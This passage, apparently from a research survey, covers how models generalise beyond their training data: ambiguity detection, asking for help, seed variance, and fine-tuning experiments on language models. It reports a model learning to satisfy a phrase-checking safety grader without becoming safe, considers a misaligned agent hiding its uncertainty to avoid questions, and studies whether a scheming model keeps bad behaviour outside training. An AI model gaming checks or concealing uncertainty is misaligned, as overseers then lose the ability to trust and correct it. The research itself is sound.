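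Here $R_c$ is the average loss on version $c$. The penalty can now reduce the difference only through the open versions. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and counted a problem as solved only if the model got every version right. On test problems written by different models and procedures from those used for training, they found:

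| Training | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% |
| GRPO with symmetric penalty | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% |
| GRPO with anchored penalty | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% |

The symmetric penalty did the most damage in safety and moral reasoning, where the scores for open versions are least reliable. The anchored penalty did not help everywhere. With GSPO, another reinforcement learning method, it lowered the mathematics result from 54.9 to 51.3 per cent.

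In a further test, the researchers replaced the judge for open safety prompts with a program that only checked for phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to satisfy the program without becoming safe, while the model trained with the anchored version also became safer according to a proper judge. This improvement depends on the anchors being reliable and on the model treating a multiple-choice question and an open request as the same problem. Even with the penalty and the normal judge, the model trained with GRPO failed on at least one version of 39 per cent of the new safety problems.

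## Detecting ambiguity instead of removing it

The methods in the last section use an assumption to select one answer for new inputs. A developer who doesn't trust any such assumption can leave several answers open, find the inputs on which they differ, and have the system ask someone, abstain or act cautiously on those inputs. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. In deployment, there is a vase on the surface. The training data don't show whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut proposes that the robot recognise the situation as unfamiliar, ask for help, and do something safe (perhaps nothing) until help arrives.

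When only a few rules still fit the data, it takes few extra labels to choose between them. In the earlier example with three rules for whole numbers, even numbers labelled "yes" leave two rules possible, and the label of one odd number would decide between them. CAL, a 1994 algorithm described in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), requests labels only for inputs on which the rules that still fit the data disagree. A neural network can represent too many functions to compare this way, so researchers instead train a few predictors that differ.

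### Training predictors to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced DivDis in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their example is a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand, which could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. Besides the labelled training images, the method needs unlabelled images from the target distribution, where the model will be deployed.

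The network has two or more output layers, called heads, on top of shared layers. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

The term $L$ is the ordinary loss on labelled images, so every head has to classify those correctly. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. $R$ discourages a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label. If animal and background are unrelated in the unlabelled images, one head can classify by animal and the other by background while all three terms stay small.

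The method then ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the few with the most disagreement, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. In this example, one label for a cow on sand would be enough.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. They removed every training picture in which bird and background conflict, so a classifier could reach zero loss using only the background. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, with two predictors in each case.

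| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two independently trained models | 34.8% |
| The same, with target labels to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels hardly helped with the independent models, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. With four labelled target images, DivDis also did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains its models one after another. The first model learns in the ordinary way. The second fits the same labelled data, with an added penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. If the models give "yes" the probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty is

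$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big)$$

When $p_1 = 0.9$, the penalty is 1.71 if $p_2$ is also 0.9, and 0.20 if $p_2$ is 0.1. In one experiment, each digit always had its own colour in training but a random colour in testing. An ordinary model classified 12.3 per cent of the test digits correctly, and the better of the two D-BAT models classified 90.2 per cent correctly.

### When every candidate is wrong

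Disagreement among candidate classifiers does not guarantee that any of them is right. Suppose the correct answer for each of two unlabelled inputs is "yes". Three classifiers that answer "no, no", "no, yes" and "yes, no" agree with one another on at most one input, yet none gets more than one right. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, with $n$ unlabelled inputs, there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers that all fit the training data but do no better than chance on those inputs, even though any two of them agree on at most half.

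DivDis and D-BAT often succeed with only two candidates, so the network's inductive bias must be supplying sensible ones. Benoit and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on this bias. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and training up to five candidates instead of two did not make up the difference.

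The unlabelled data matter just as much. DivDis favours heads whose predictions are statistically independent. If animal and background still match in 90 per cent of the target images, and both classes are equally common, a head that predicts the animal and one that predicts the background have a mutual information of about 0.37 nats, so DivDis penalises the correct pair. D-BAT works best when the two features conflict on every unlabelled input. Benoit and colleagues found that performance fell by up to 30 points when the proportion of conflicting inputs moved away from the one that suits each method.

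Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, respond to this problem with a method, ACE, that needs only a lower limit on how often the features conflict in the target data. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a limit of 10 per cent, ACE picks the 100 on which the heads are closest to disagreeing and trains the heads to disagree confidently on those. The heads may agree on the rest. Across six datasets, ACE with a limit of 10 per cent did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the true rate of conflict was 10 per cent, but its accuracy fell as the true rate rose. With a limit of 50 per cent, it did best at true rates of 50 per cent or more and poorly below that. The assumption is easier to satisfy, but a developer still has to choose a limit fairly close to the true rate. Daniels and colleagues offer a way to estimate that rate from the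 loss on held-out data, without target labels.

A more basic problem is that the disagreement penalty is also an average over a particular set of inputs. Suppose the second D-BAT model copies the first on inputs that resemble the training data and reverses its answers on inputs that resemble the unlabelled data. It then satisfies both parts of the objective without learning a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two datasets apart is easier than learning diverse features.

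The methods also need suitable unlabelled inputs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) lists the need for supplied OOD samples among the limits of such training, along with the computation required. The samples do not always have to match the test distribution. When Pagliardini and colleagues tested on the digits 0 to 4 but used only 5 to 9 as unlabelled data, D-BAT still reached 90.1 per cent accuracy. On a harder task, which paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 58.0 per cent when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A deployed system can also collect unlabelled inputs as it runs, but that is too late if the first unfamiliar input is dangerous.

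### What asking for help can guarantee

An agent cannot learn by trial and error to avoid mistakes it cannot undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other leads to a reward of 0. Nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the two actions before it chooses, just as no training input between 0 and 1 distinguishes $f$ from $g$, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward without some further assumption.

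Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. They also assume local generalisation, meaning that what the agent learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as the distance between them grows. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm and asks the mentor when a situation is too far from everything it has asked about before.

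Their theorem shows that the number of questions and the regret over $T$ steps both grow more slowly than $T$. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. The agent's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare. An early irreparable error would reduce reward at every later step, so the theorem also implies that such errors become improbable as $T$ grows if the mentor would have avoided them.

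The guarantee weakens quickly when situations can differ in many ways. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound on regret grows as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Halving the average regret per step then takes $2^{2n+2}$ times as many steps, which is 16 times for $n = 1$ and about four million times for $n = 10$. The theorem also limits how complex the mentor's behaviour can be, and it requires the agent to compute similarities perfectly, a requirement Plaut calls unrealistic.

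If there is no mentor, the agent may be able to abstain. Plaut describes a 2026 result with Sarah Liaw in which abstaining always earns 0, while acting on what the agent learned in training may earn a positive reward or a large negative one. They assume that the reward for acting is positive at a fully familiar point and changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. For example, if the reward is 1 at the familiar point and can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, it is at least -0.5 at distance 1.5 but could be -99 at distance 100. The agent therefore experiments only near the familiar point and abstains further out, and it experiments in a wider region if the deployment is longer. Its average reward approaches that of the best policy if situations are drawn independently from one distribution. The agent also needs a safe fallback, which a car in fast traffic may not have.

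### Recognising when to ask

An agent that can ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out. Usually this is a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and the support-invariance argument applies to detectors too. Two detectors can both accept every training input and still give different results for the vase.

A detector can have an easier task than the model it protects. A system that requests guidance on every input outside the interval from 0 to 1 avoids the error at $x = 2$ without any information about whether $f$ or $g$ is right. This works well when the input is a single number, but nearly every long prompt is new, so a system that requested guidance on everything new would do so almost every time. A useful detector has to ignore a mug of an unfamiliar colour and flag a vase, and the training data may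 not show which differences matter.

An experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game, shows how hard detecting ambiguity can be. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. Pavel Czempin, Plaut and colleagues then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared methods of deciding when to do so. Two established ways of detecting OOD inputs, an ensemble and a method called SVDD, did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect. The ensemble may also have failed because all its members had learned to run right and so agreed on the wrong action.

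Two simple methods did better. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other it asked with a fixed probability at every step. The second works because an agent that has missed the coin stays in the level longer and has more chances to ask. Plaut notes that this method depends on the wrong goal being harmless. If touching the wall killed the agent, asking afterwards would be useless.

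The evidence from language models is somewhat more encouraging. Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer was a poor estimate of how often it was right. That probability still helped predict which answers were right, more so in more capable models. In another study, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with tools. A prompt telling them to quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The study did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may have come from the general reminder to be safe.

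Even a good detector can produce more questions than people can answer. Suppose one input in 1,000 is ambiguous, and a detector flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 ambiguous ones and 4,995 ordinary ones. Plaut replies that this is still less work than constant supervision, and that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision.

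Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent might hide its uncertainty to avoid questions. The proposal is meant to be part of training, where a designer would give the agent a reason to ask by making it uncertain about its own objective. But an agent that reliably asks during training may not ask in new situations, because asking is also a behaviour that has to generalise.

### Predicting behaviour from a model's internals

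Two models with the same outputs on familiar inputs may compute them differently, and examining the computation might allow a researcher to predict where the models will diverge. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score using circuits, the small sets of neurons and connections that produce a particular prediction.

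For each class, such as "dog", they extract a circuit from the model's processing of photographs and another from its processing of, say, cartoons. They compare every circuit from one domain with every circuit from the other, which gives a table of similarities $S_{ij}$ between class $i$ in one and class $j$ in the other. With $c$ classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}$$

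The score is high if the model recognises dogs in much the same way in both domains and recognises horses differently from dogs. If same-class similarities average 0.75 and different-class similarities average 0.25, the score is 0.5.

Banerjee and colleagues computed the score for 48 image classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. They trained the classifiers on all but one domain of each benchmark and compared the ranking by score with the ranking by accuracy on the domain left out. The rank correlation was 0.88 on PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and 0.82 and 0.79 on two larger benchmarks. CKA, a common measure that compares activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58 on PACS.

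These correlations are high for a method that uses no data from the new domain, but the method needs several training domains. With only one, the correlation fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52. Ranking the classifiers by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains already gave a correlation of 0.73 on PACS, so the classifiers evidently differed in quality on familiar images. The experiment therefore does not establish how well the score separates models that do equally well on those images. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes reliable as the number of sampled domains grows, assuming that a model with higher average accuracy across domains also has a higher average score. They checked this assumption on their benchmarks but did not prove it.

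Interpreting a model's internals can run into the same ambiguity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish could represent "doctor" or "male", and the training text fits both readings. To tell which is right, a researcher needs an input that separates them, such as a sentence about a female doctor. The model's translation would show how it behaves on that sentence without any interpretation, though examining the neuron may give the researcher the idea of testing it. The paper also cites a case in which a feature associated with refusing requests, identified from chat data, did not carry over to web text.

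## Whether equally good models differ outside the training distribution

The support-invariance argument proves that models with the same loss can behave differently on new inputs, but not that ordinary training ever produces such models. One way to test this is to repeat a training run many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. If the resulting models do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently outside it, the loss leaves behaviour undetermined in practice as well as in theory. If they agree everywhere, the architecture, the training procedure or the data must have determined the behaviour that the loss left open.

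Experiments have given mixed results on whether equally good models differ outside the training distribution. Small models trained on data deliberately chosen to fit more than one rule often learn different rules, but large collections of image classifiers follow a very regular pattern when the inputs change.

### Repeating a run with a new seed

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gathered the early evidence that equally good models diverge outside the training distribution. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, so cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the early data determine little more than that difference. The pairs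 $\beta = 1.3$, $D = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $D = 10$ both give growth of 0.3 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 3 per cent of the population infectious and the second with about 40 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of $D$.

They then turned to full-sized neural networks, training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photographs in ImageNet and fine-tuning 30 copies of a larger classifier called BiT from a single pretrained model. They tested the copies on altered versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy and the standard deviation between copies.

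| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The spread in accuracy among copies of ResNet-50 is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do well on pixelated ones. With 50,000 test images, chance differences in which images a copy gets right would produce a spread of less than 0.2 points. But changing the brightness made little difference to how closely the copies agreed, so the divergence depends heavily on the kind of change.

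The networks have almost equal accuracy on ObjectNet, but their answers often differ. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers to 51 per cent of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 16 per cent of ImageNet ones. They agreed on the other 49 per cent of ObjectNet photographs. Both can have been right on at most 26 per cent, so they gave the same wrong answer to at least 23 per cent, far more than coincidence would produce with so many possible labels. Some of what these networks do on unfamiliar photographs is therefore common to all the copies, and some of it depends on the seed.

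D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, five times from scratch and made 20 fine-tuned versions of each copy to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. On sentences about people in various occupations, the researchers measured how closely each model's preference for "she" or "he" followed the actual share of women in the occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found large differences between fine-tuned copies of BERT on another task.

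In one standard case, separately trained copies of a model are almost equally good, and the held-out test is not too coarse to reveal a large difference between them. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. At the longest, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when he split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their success was almost all luck. Jordan estimates that the true variance in accuracy was about twenty times smaller than the variance on the test set, which would make the true standard deviation between runs about 0.03 points.

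Copies of a well-trained classifier are almost equally accurate on the training distribution, even though they get different images wrong. For example, 36 per cent of runs classified one photograph correctly and 61 per cent classified another correctly, and whether a run got the first right was practically unrelated to whether it got the second right. Jordan found, however, that some runs are truly better than others when the test images come from a different distribution. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that chance could explain the differences in accuracy between their copies on ImageNet, but not on ObjectNet.

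### Training data that fit two rules

It is hard to say what the copies of an image classifier disagree about, because we have no list of the rules they might have learned. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) used an artificial grammar task with two known candidate rules. A small transformer had to turn statements into questions by moving a verb such as "does" to the front. One rule moves the first such verb in the sentence, while the correct rule in English moves the one that belongs to the main clause. For "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", both rules give the same question. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the main-clause rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

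All the training questions were ambiguous. The models also practised copying statements word for word, and these could include statements with a clause interrupting the main sentence, such as "who doesn't sing". Qin and colleagues varied the share of statements with such a clause and trained 50 models on each mixture.

Every model reached 100 per cent accuracy on held-out ambiguous questions. On unambiguous questions, every run whose behaviour settled ended at either 0 or 100 per cent, because it had adopted one rule or the other. With some mixtures, the 50 seeds split between the two rules. In other runs, accuracy on unambiguous questions kept swinging during training while accuracy on ambiguous ones stayed constant. Stopping one of those runs a little earlier or later can therefore produce an equally good model that behaves differently, even with the same seed.

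The same experiment also provides some of the best evidence that data can remove the ambiguity. None of the statements the models copied showed how to form an unambiguous question, but these statements largely determined how the models would form one. Without any interrupted statements to copy, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all the copied statements were interrupted, the models strongly favoured it. The variety of sentence structures among the interrupted statements also mattered. With fewer than five structures, the models applied the correct rule only to structures they had seen. Training became unstable with about five to twenty, and with at least fifty, the models reliably applied the rule to unseen structures too.

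Another experiment used multiplication tables from group theory. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, and its multiplication table lists the result for every pair. Two different groups of the same size can have tables that agree in more than half of their cells. Researchers trained small networks only on the cells where two such tables agree, then examined the networks' outputs for the remaining cells.

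For one pair of groups with 24 elements each, they trained 10,000 networks. About 6.5 per cent learned the complete table of the first group, the group of all rearrangements of four objects. About 0.5 per cent learned the other group's table, and 93 per cent learned neither. In the untrained cells, the answers of this last set of networks varied widely and were not simply a mix of the two tables, although some may have followed simple rules that nobody identified.

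The researchers also tested a larger pair of groups, with 120 elements each, whose tables agree in 7,920 of 14,400 cells. Networks trained on a random 60 per cent of those shared cells always correctly filled in the other 40 per cent, which came from the same distribution, but usually followed neither group in the cells where the tables conflict. In another test, the researchers took networks that had already learned one group's full table and continued training them on the shared cells alone. About 7 per cent of these networks partly lost the rest of the table while still getting every shared cell right.

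Training produced some outcomes far more often than others. Among the 10,000 networks, thirteen times as many learned the first group as the second, and for another pair, the networks only ever learned the group in which the order of multiplication makes no difference. The models were equally accurate on the training cells, but those that learned the more common group tended to end with a slightly lower training loss. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce models that behave differently outside the support. Because it used tiny networks and a task chosen for its ambiguity, it doesn't show how often this happens with models trained on text.

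### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence for agreement comes from a much larger collection of models, the more than 3,000 that Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained for *Accuracy on the Line*. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, with different settings, training lengths and amounts of data. Each was tested on held-out data and on data from a changed distribution. On many datasets, plotting one accuracy against the other gave almost a straight line. If behaviour outside the training distribution were largely undetermined, one would expect the points to be widely scattered.

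The line appears after a change of scale that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100 per cent:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of datasets. If $a = -0.5$ and $b = 1$, for example, a model with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar data should have about 87 per cent on the new data, and a model with 90 per cent should have about 78 per cent.

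$R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a newly collected version, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy on data from the training distribution reliably improves it on these new data too.

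They also report exceptions, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients in which the test images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. The differences persisted after the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so they came from the choice of model as well as the random seed.

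Accuracy outside the training distribution can even fall as accuracy within it rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this reversal across more than 400 classifiers of satellite images. They made the region of the world a misleading clue to the right label and corrupted many of the training labels. Among models that memorised every training label, those that were more accurate within the training distribution were less accurate outside it. When the labels were not corrupted, or training stopped before the models had memorised them, the two accuracies rose together, as they usually do.

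Their explanation is easiest to follow for a linear classifier. To memorise a wrong label, the classifier has to use features irrelevant to the task, and it gives each a small weight. On familiar data, the effects of these features mostly cancel. But if a change in distribution shifts many of them in an unfavourable direction, their effects add up. With 1,000 irrelevant features, weights of at least 0.01 and an average unfavourable shift of 0.5, the classifier's score moves by at least 5, enough to reverse any prediction with a smaller score. More training data of the same quality contain more wrong labels to memorise, and in the linear experiments, larger datasets improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data.

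An average over new data may also conceal groups of inputs on which the pattern fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups. MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a chest X-ray example in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 per cent of patients at another, though the average over all patients hid this. A method that searches for failures will tend to find some, so the result is weak evidence of how common they are, although the group affected in this example was large.

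### Fifty language models

Image classifiers and toy grammars may be poor guides to language models, which train on far more varied data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful public collection for checking language models directly. It contains 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their initial weights and in how the training text was shuffled and divided up.

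Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds. On the four tests where all models did better than guessing, only two runs differed noticeably from the rest. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden jumps in their loss during training. The researchers could also read much the same grammatical information from the models' internal activations across seeds.

The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

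$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{same}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Kappa is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement. On two of the tests reported in detail, it settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models choose the same option 62.5 per cent of the time. Kappa was higher early in training, about 0.7, when the models were worse. These models were very small by current standards, and small models that often guess will disagree.

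*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports similar results for grammar, from tests of language models with three seeds in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the highest and lowest seed was 0.02, and 90% of gaps were no larger than 0.16. The gaps tended to be largest for the phenomena the models had learned least well.

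Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked beneath the answers at the probabilities. They took five PolyPythias runs of each size and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of different seeds, on ordinary text held out from training. The agreement between seeds went through four phases:

| Training steps | What happens |
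|---|---|
| Up to about 16 | All models give every token a similar probability, so there is little change |
| 16 to 256 | Seeds become more alike as they learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Seeds move apart as they start to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Seeds slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models improved while their predictions diverged. The smallest models never converged again and finished about as far apart as they had started. Across seeds, models ended with similar predictions for common words and function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare tokens ended further apart than at the beginning of training.

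The reconvergence of larger models supports the view that scale reduces the differences between seeds, but part of it follows from the loss itself. If two models both come close to the true next-token probabilities on ordinary text, they must also be close to each other there. By Pinsker's inequality, a model whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum has probabilities that differ from the true ones by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ on average, measured by total variation distance. Two such models can therefore differ by at most twice that, which is 0.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and shrinks as the models improve. Like the loss, the inequality puts little limit on disagreement after rare prefixes and none after prefixes with probability zero. The held-out text that Fehlauer and colleagues used contains few rare prefixes and no prefixes with probability zero.

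### How both sets of findings can be true

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to, partly because accuracy is a coarse summary of behaviour. In both the ObjectNet and PolyPythias results, accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but many individual answers did.

A high $R^2$ is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because it depends on how widely the models' accuracies range. Suppose the OOD accuracies in a collection centre on 50 per cent, with two thirds of the models between 24 and 76 per cent. On the stretched scale, that is a standard deviation of 0.7. Now suppose that models with identical in-distribution accuracy still differ on the new data with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, or 0.05 on the same scale. Then

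$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{0.05}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 0.995$$

That fit is as good as most of those Miller and colleagues report, yet the spread between equally good models is nearly as large as the one D'Amour and colleagues found on pixelated images. The line is mainly evidence that models that do better on the training distribution also do better outside it. It is much less informative about models that do equally well on the training distribution, which are the ones the support-invariance argument is about.

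How much equally good models differ depends even more on the kind of new input. A new set of photographs of the same ten classes contains the same sorts of object, lighting and background as the old set, in slightly different proportions, so few of its images distinguish between rules that fit the training data equally well. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the standard benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They show that accuracy on the line can arise because the benchmarks leave out the changes that would hurt a model relying on a misleading clue. In the grammar and group experiments, by contrast, the designers removed every training example that could have decided between the rules, then tested the models only on examples of that kind. The earlier experiment with a's and b's has the same design, and there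 too the rate of following the rule varied widely between seeds.

Whether equally good models diverge therefore depends largely on how often the training data contain inputs that separate the rules a model might learn. The results of Qin and colleagues suggest that indirect evidence, such as copied statements, can also help separate them. Web text is so varied that it probably settles most questions of English grammar for a large model, whatever the random seed. It is much less likely to settle how a model should act in situations nobody has written about. Claims that training "nearly always" reaches the same extrapolation are well supported for mild changes of distribution, but poorly supported for inputs on which two plausible rules disagree despite fitting the training data equally well.

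### A test for large current models

Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for models as large as those companies now deploy. Comparing models from different companies cannot replace it, because their data, architectures and training methods differ too. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but the checkpoints were not public.

In a decisive experiment, researchers would train several copies of a large model through every stage of training, including the later stages that turn it into an assistant, and change only the random seeds. They would first confirm that the copies have nearly the same held-out loss and test scores, then compare their answers on three sets of prompts: fresh samples from the training distribution, prompts from a slightly different source, and prompts on which two rules that both fit the training data give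 different answers. For the last set, they would need to search the training data to make sure that no example favours one rule over the other.

The researchers should compare individual answers as well as average scores, and measure how often each copy disagrees with itself on the same prompt. If copies disagree with one another on the third set hardly more often than each disagrees with itself, ordinary training determines which rule they follow at that scale, at least for the rules tested. If some copies consistently follow one rule and some the other, the loss still leaves the choice of rule undetermined in large models. Repeating the later stages of training several times from each pretrained copy, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BERT, would show at which stage the copies begin to differ.

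The number of copies limits what such an experiment can rule out. If 5 per cent of runs follow a different rule, ten copies have a 60 per cent chance of including none of them, and it takes 59 copies to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. For an outcome as rare as the second group table, which one network in 200 learned, it would take about 600. Ten copies could show that large models commonly differ, but agreement among all ten would not rule out a difference that appears in one run out of twenty. Repeating only the later stages from a single pretrained model would take less compute. That version would not test the effect of pretraining, but disagreement between the copies would still be enough to show that training leaves their behaviour undetermined.

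## How language models generalise when training fits two behaviours

Developers would want to know what a large language model will do with new prompts before they release it, even if every copy of the model generalised in the same way. One way to study this is to fine-tune a model on prompts where two behaviours produce the same answer, then test it on prompts where they produce different ones. The fine-tuning prompts are the training distribution $P$, and the loss on them gives little or no reason to prefer either behaviour.

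### Following a tag or ignoring it

In *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible...*, Xu, Westover and colleagues (2026) ran many experiments of this kind on production models, usually a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. They wanted to know whether a model that behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, as a scheming model might, would keep its bad behaviour if developers trained it further on prompts where it already behaves well.

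In one experiment, each prompt asked an everyday question, such as how to make a cake, and had a tag for the language of the answer. The model followed the tag before this training. In training, the tag was always English, so following the tag and always answering in English produced the same behaviour. Afterwards, the model answered in English even when the tag was Spanish.

In another experiment, the training prompts asked for correct answers to school mathematics problems, and the test prompts told the model to act as a careless student and make at least one mistake. The trained model gave correct answers anyway. In both experiments, the model already behaved as intended on at least 95 per cent of the training prompts before training, and training did not raise that rate, so a developer who watched only those prompts would not have noticed the change.

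Xu and colleagues compared four training methods. In off-policy fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate another model's answers, such as those of GPT-4o mini, and in self-distillation it learned to imitate its own. The other two were versions of reinforcement learning with different reward functions. Off-policy fine-tuning changed behaviour on the test prompts most often. This is surprising because the model that supplied the answers would also have followed a Spanish tag, so the trained model acquired a behaviour that neither model had before.

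It is even harder to see why self-distillation should change anything. If the answers $y$ are random samples from the model's own probabilities $p_\theta$, the average gradient at the start of training is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

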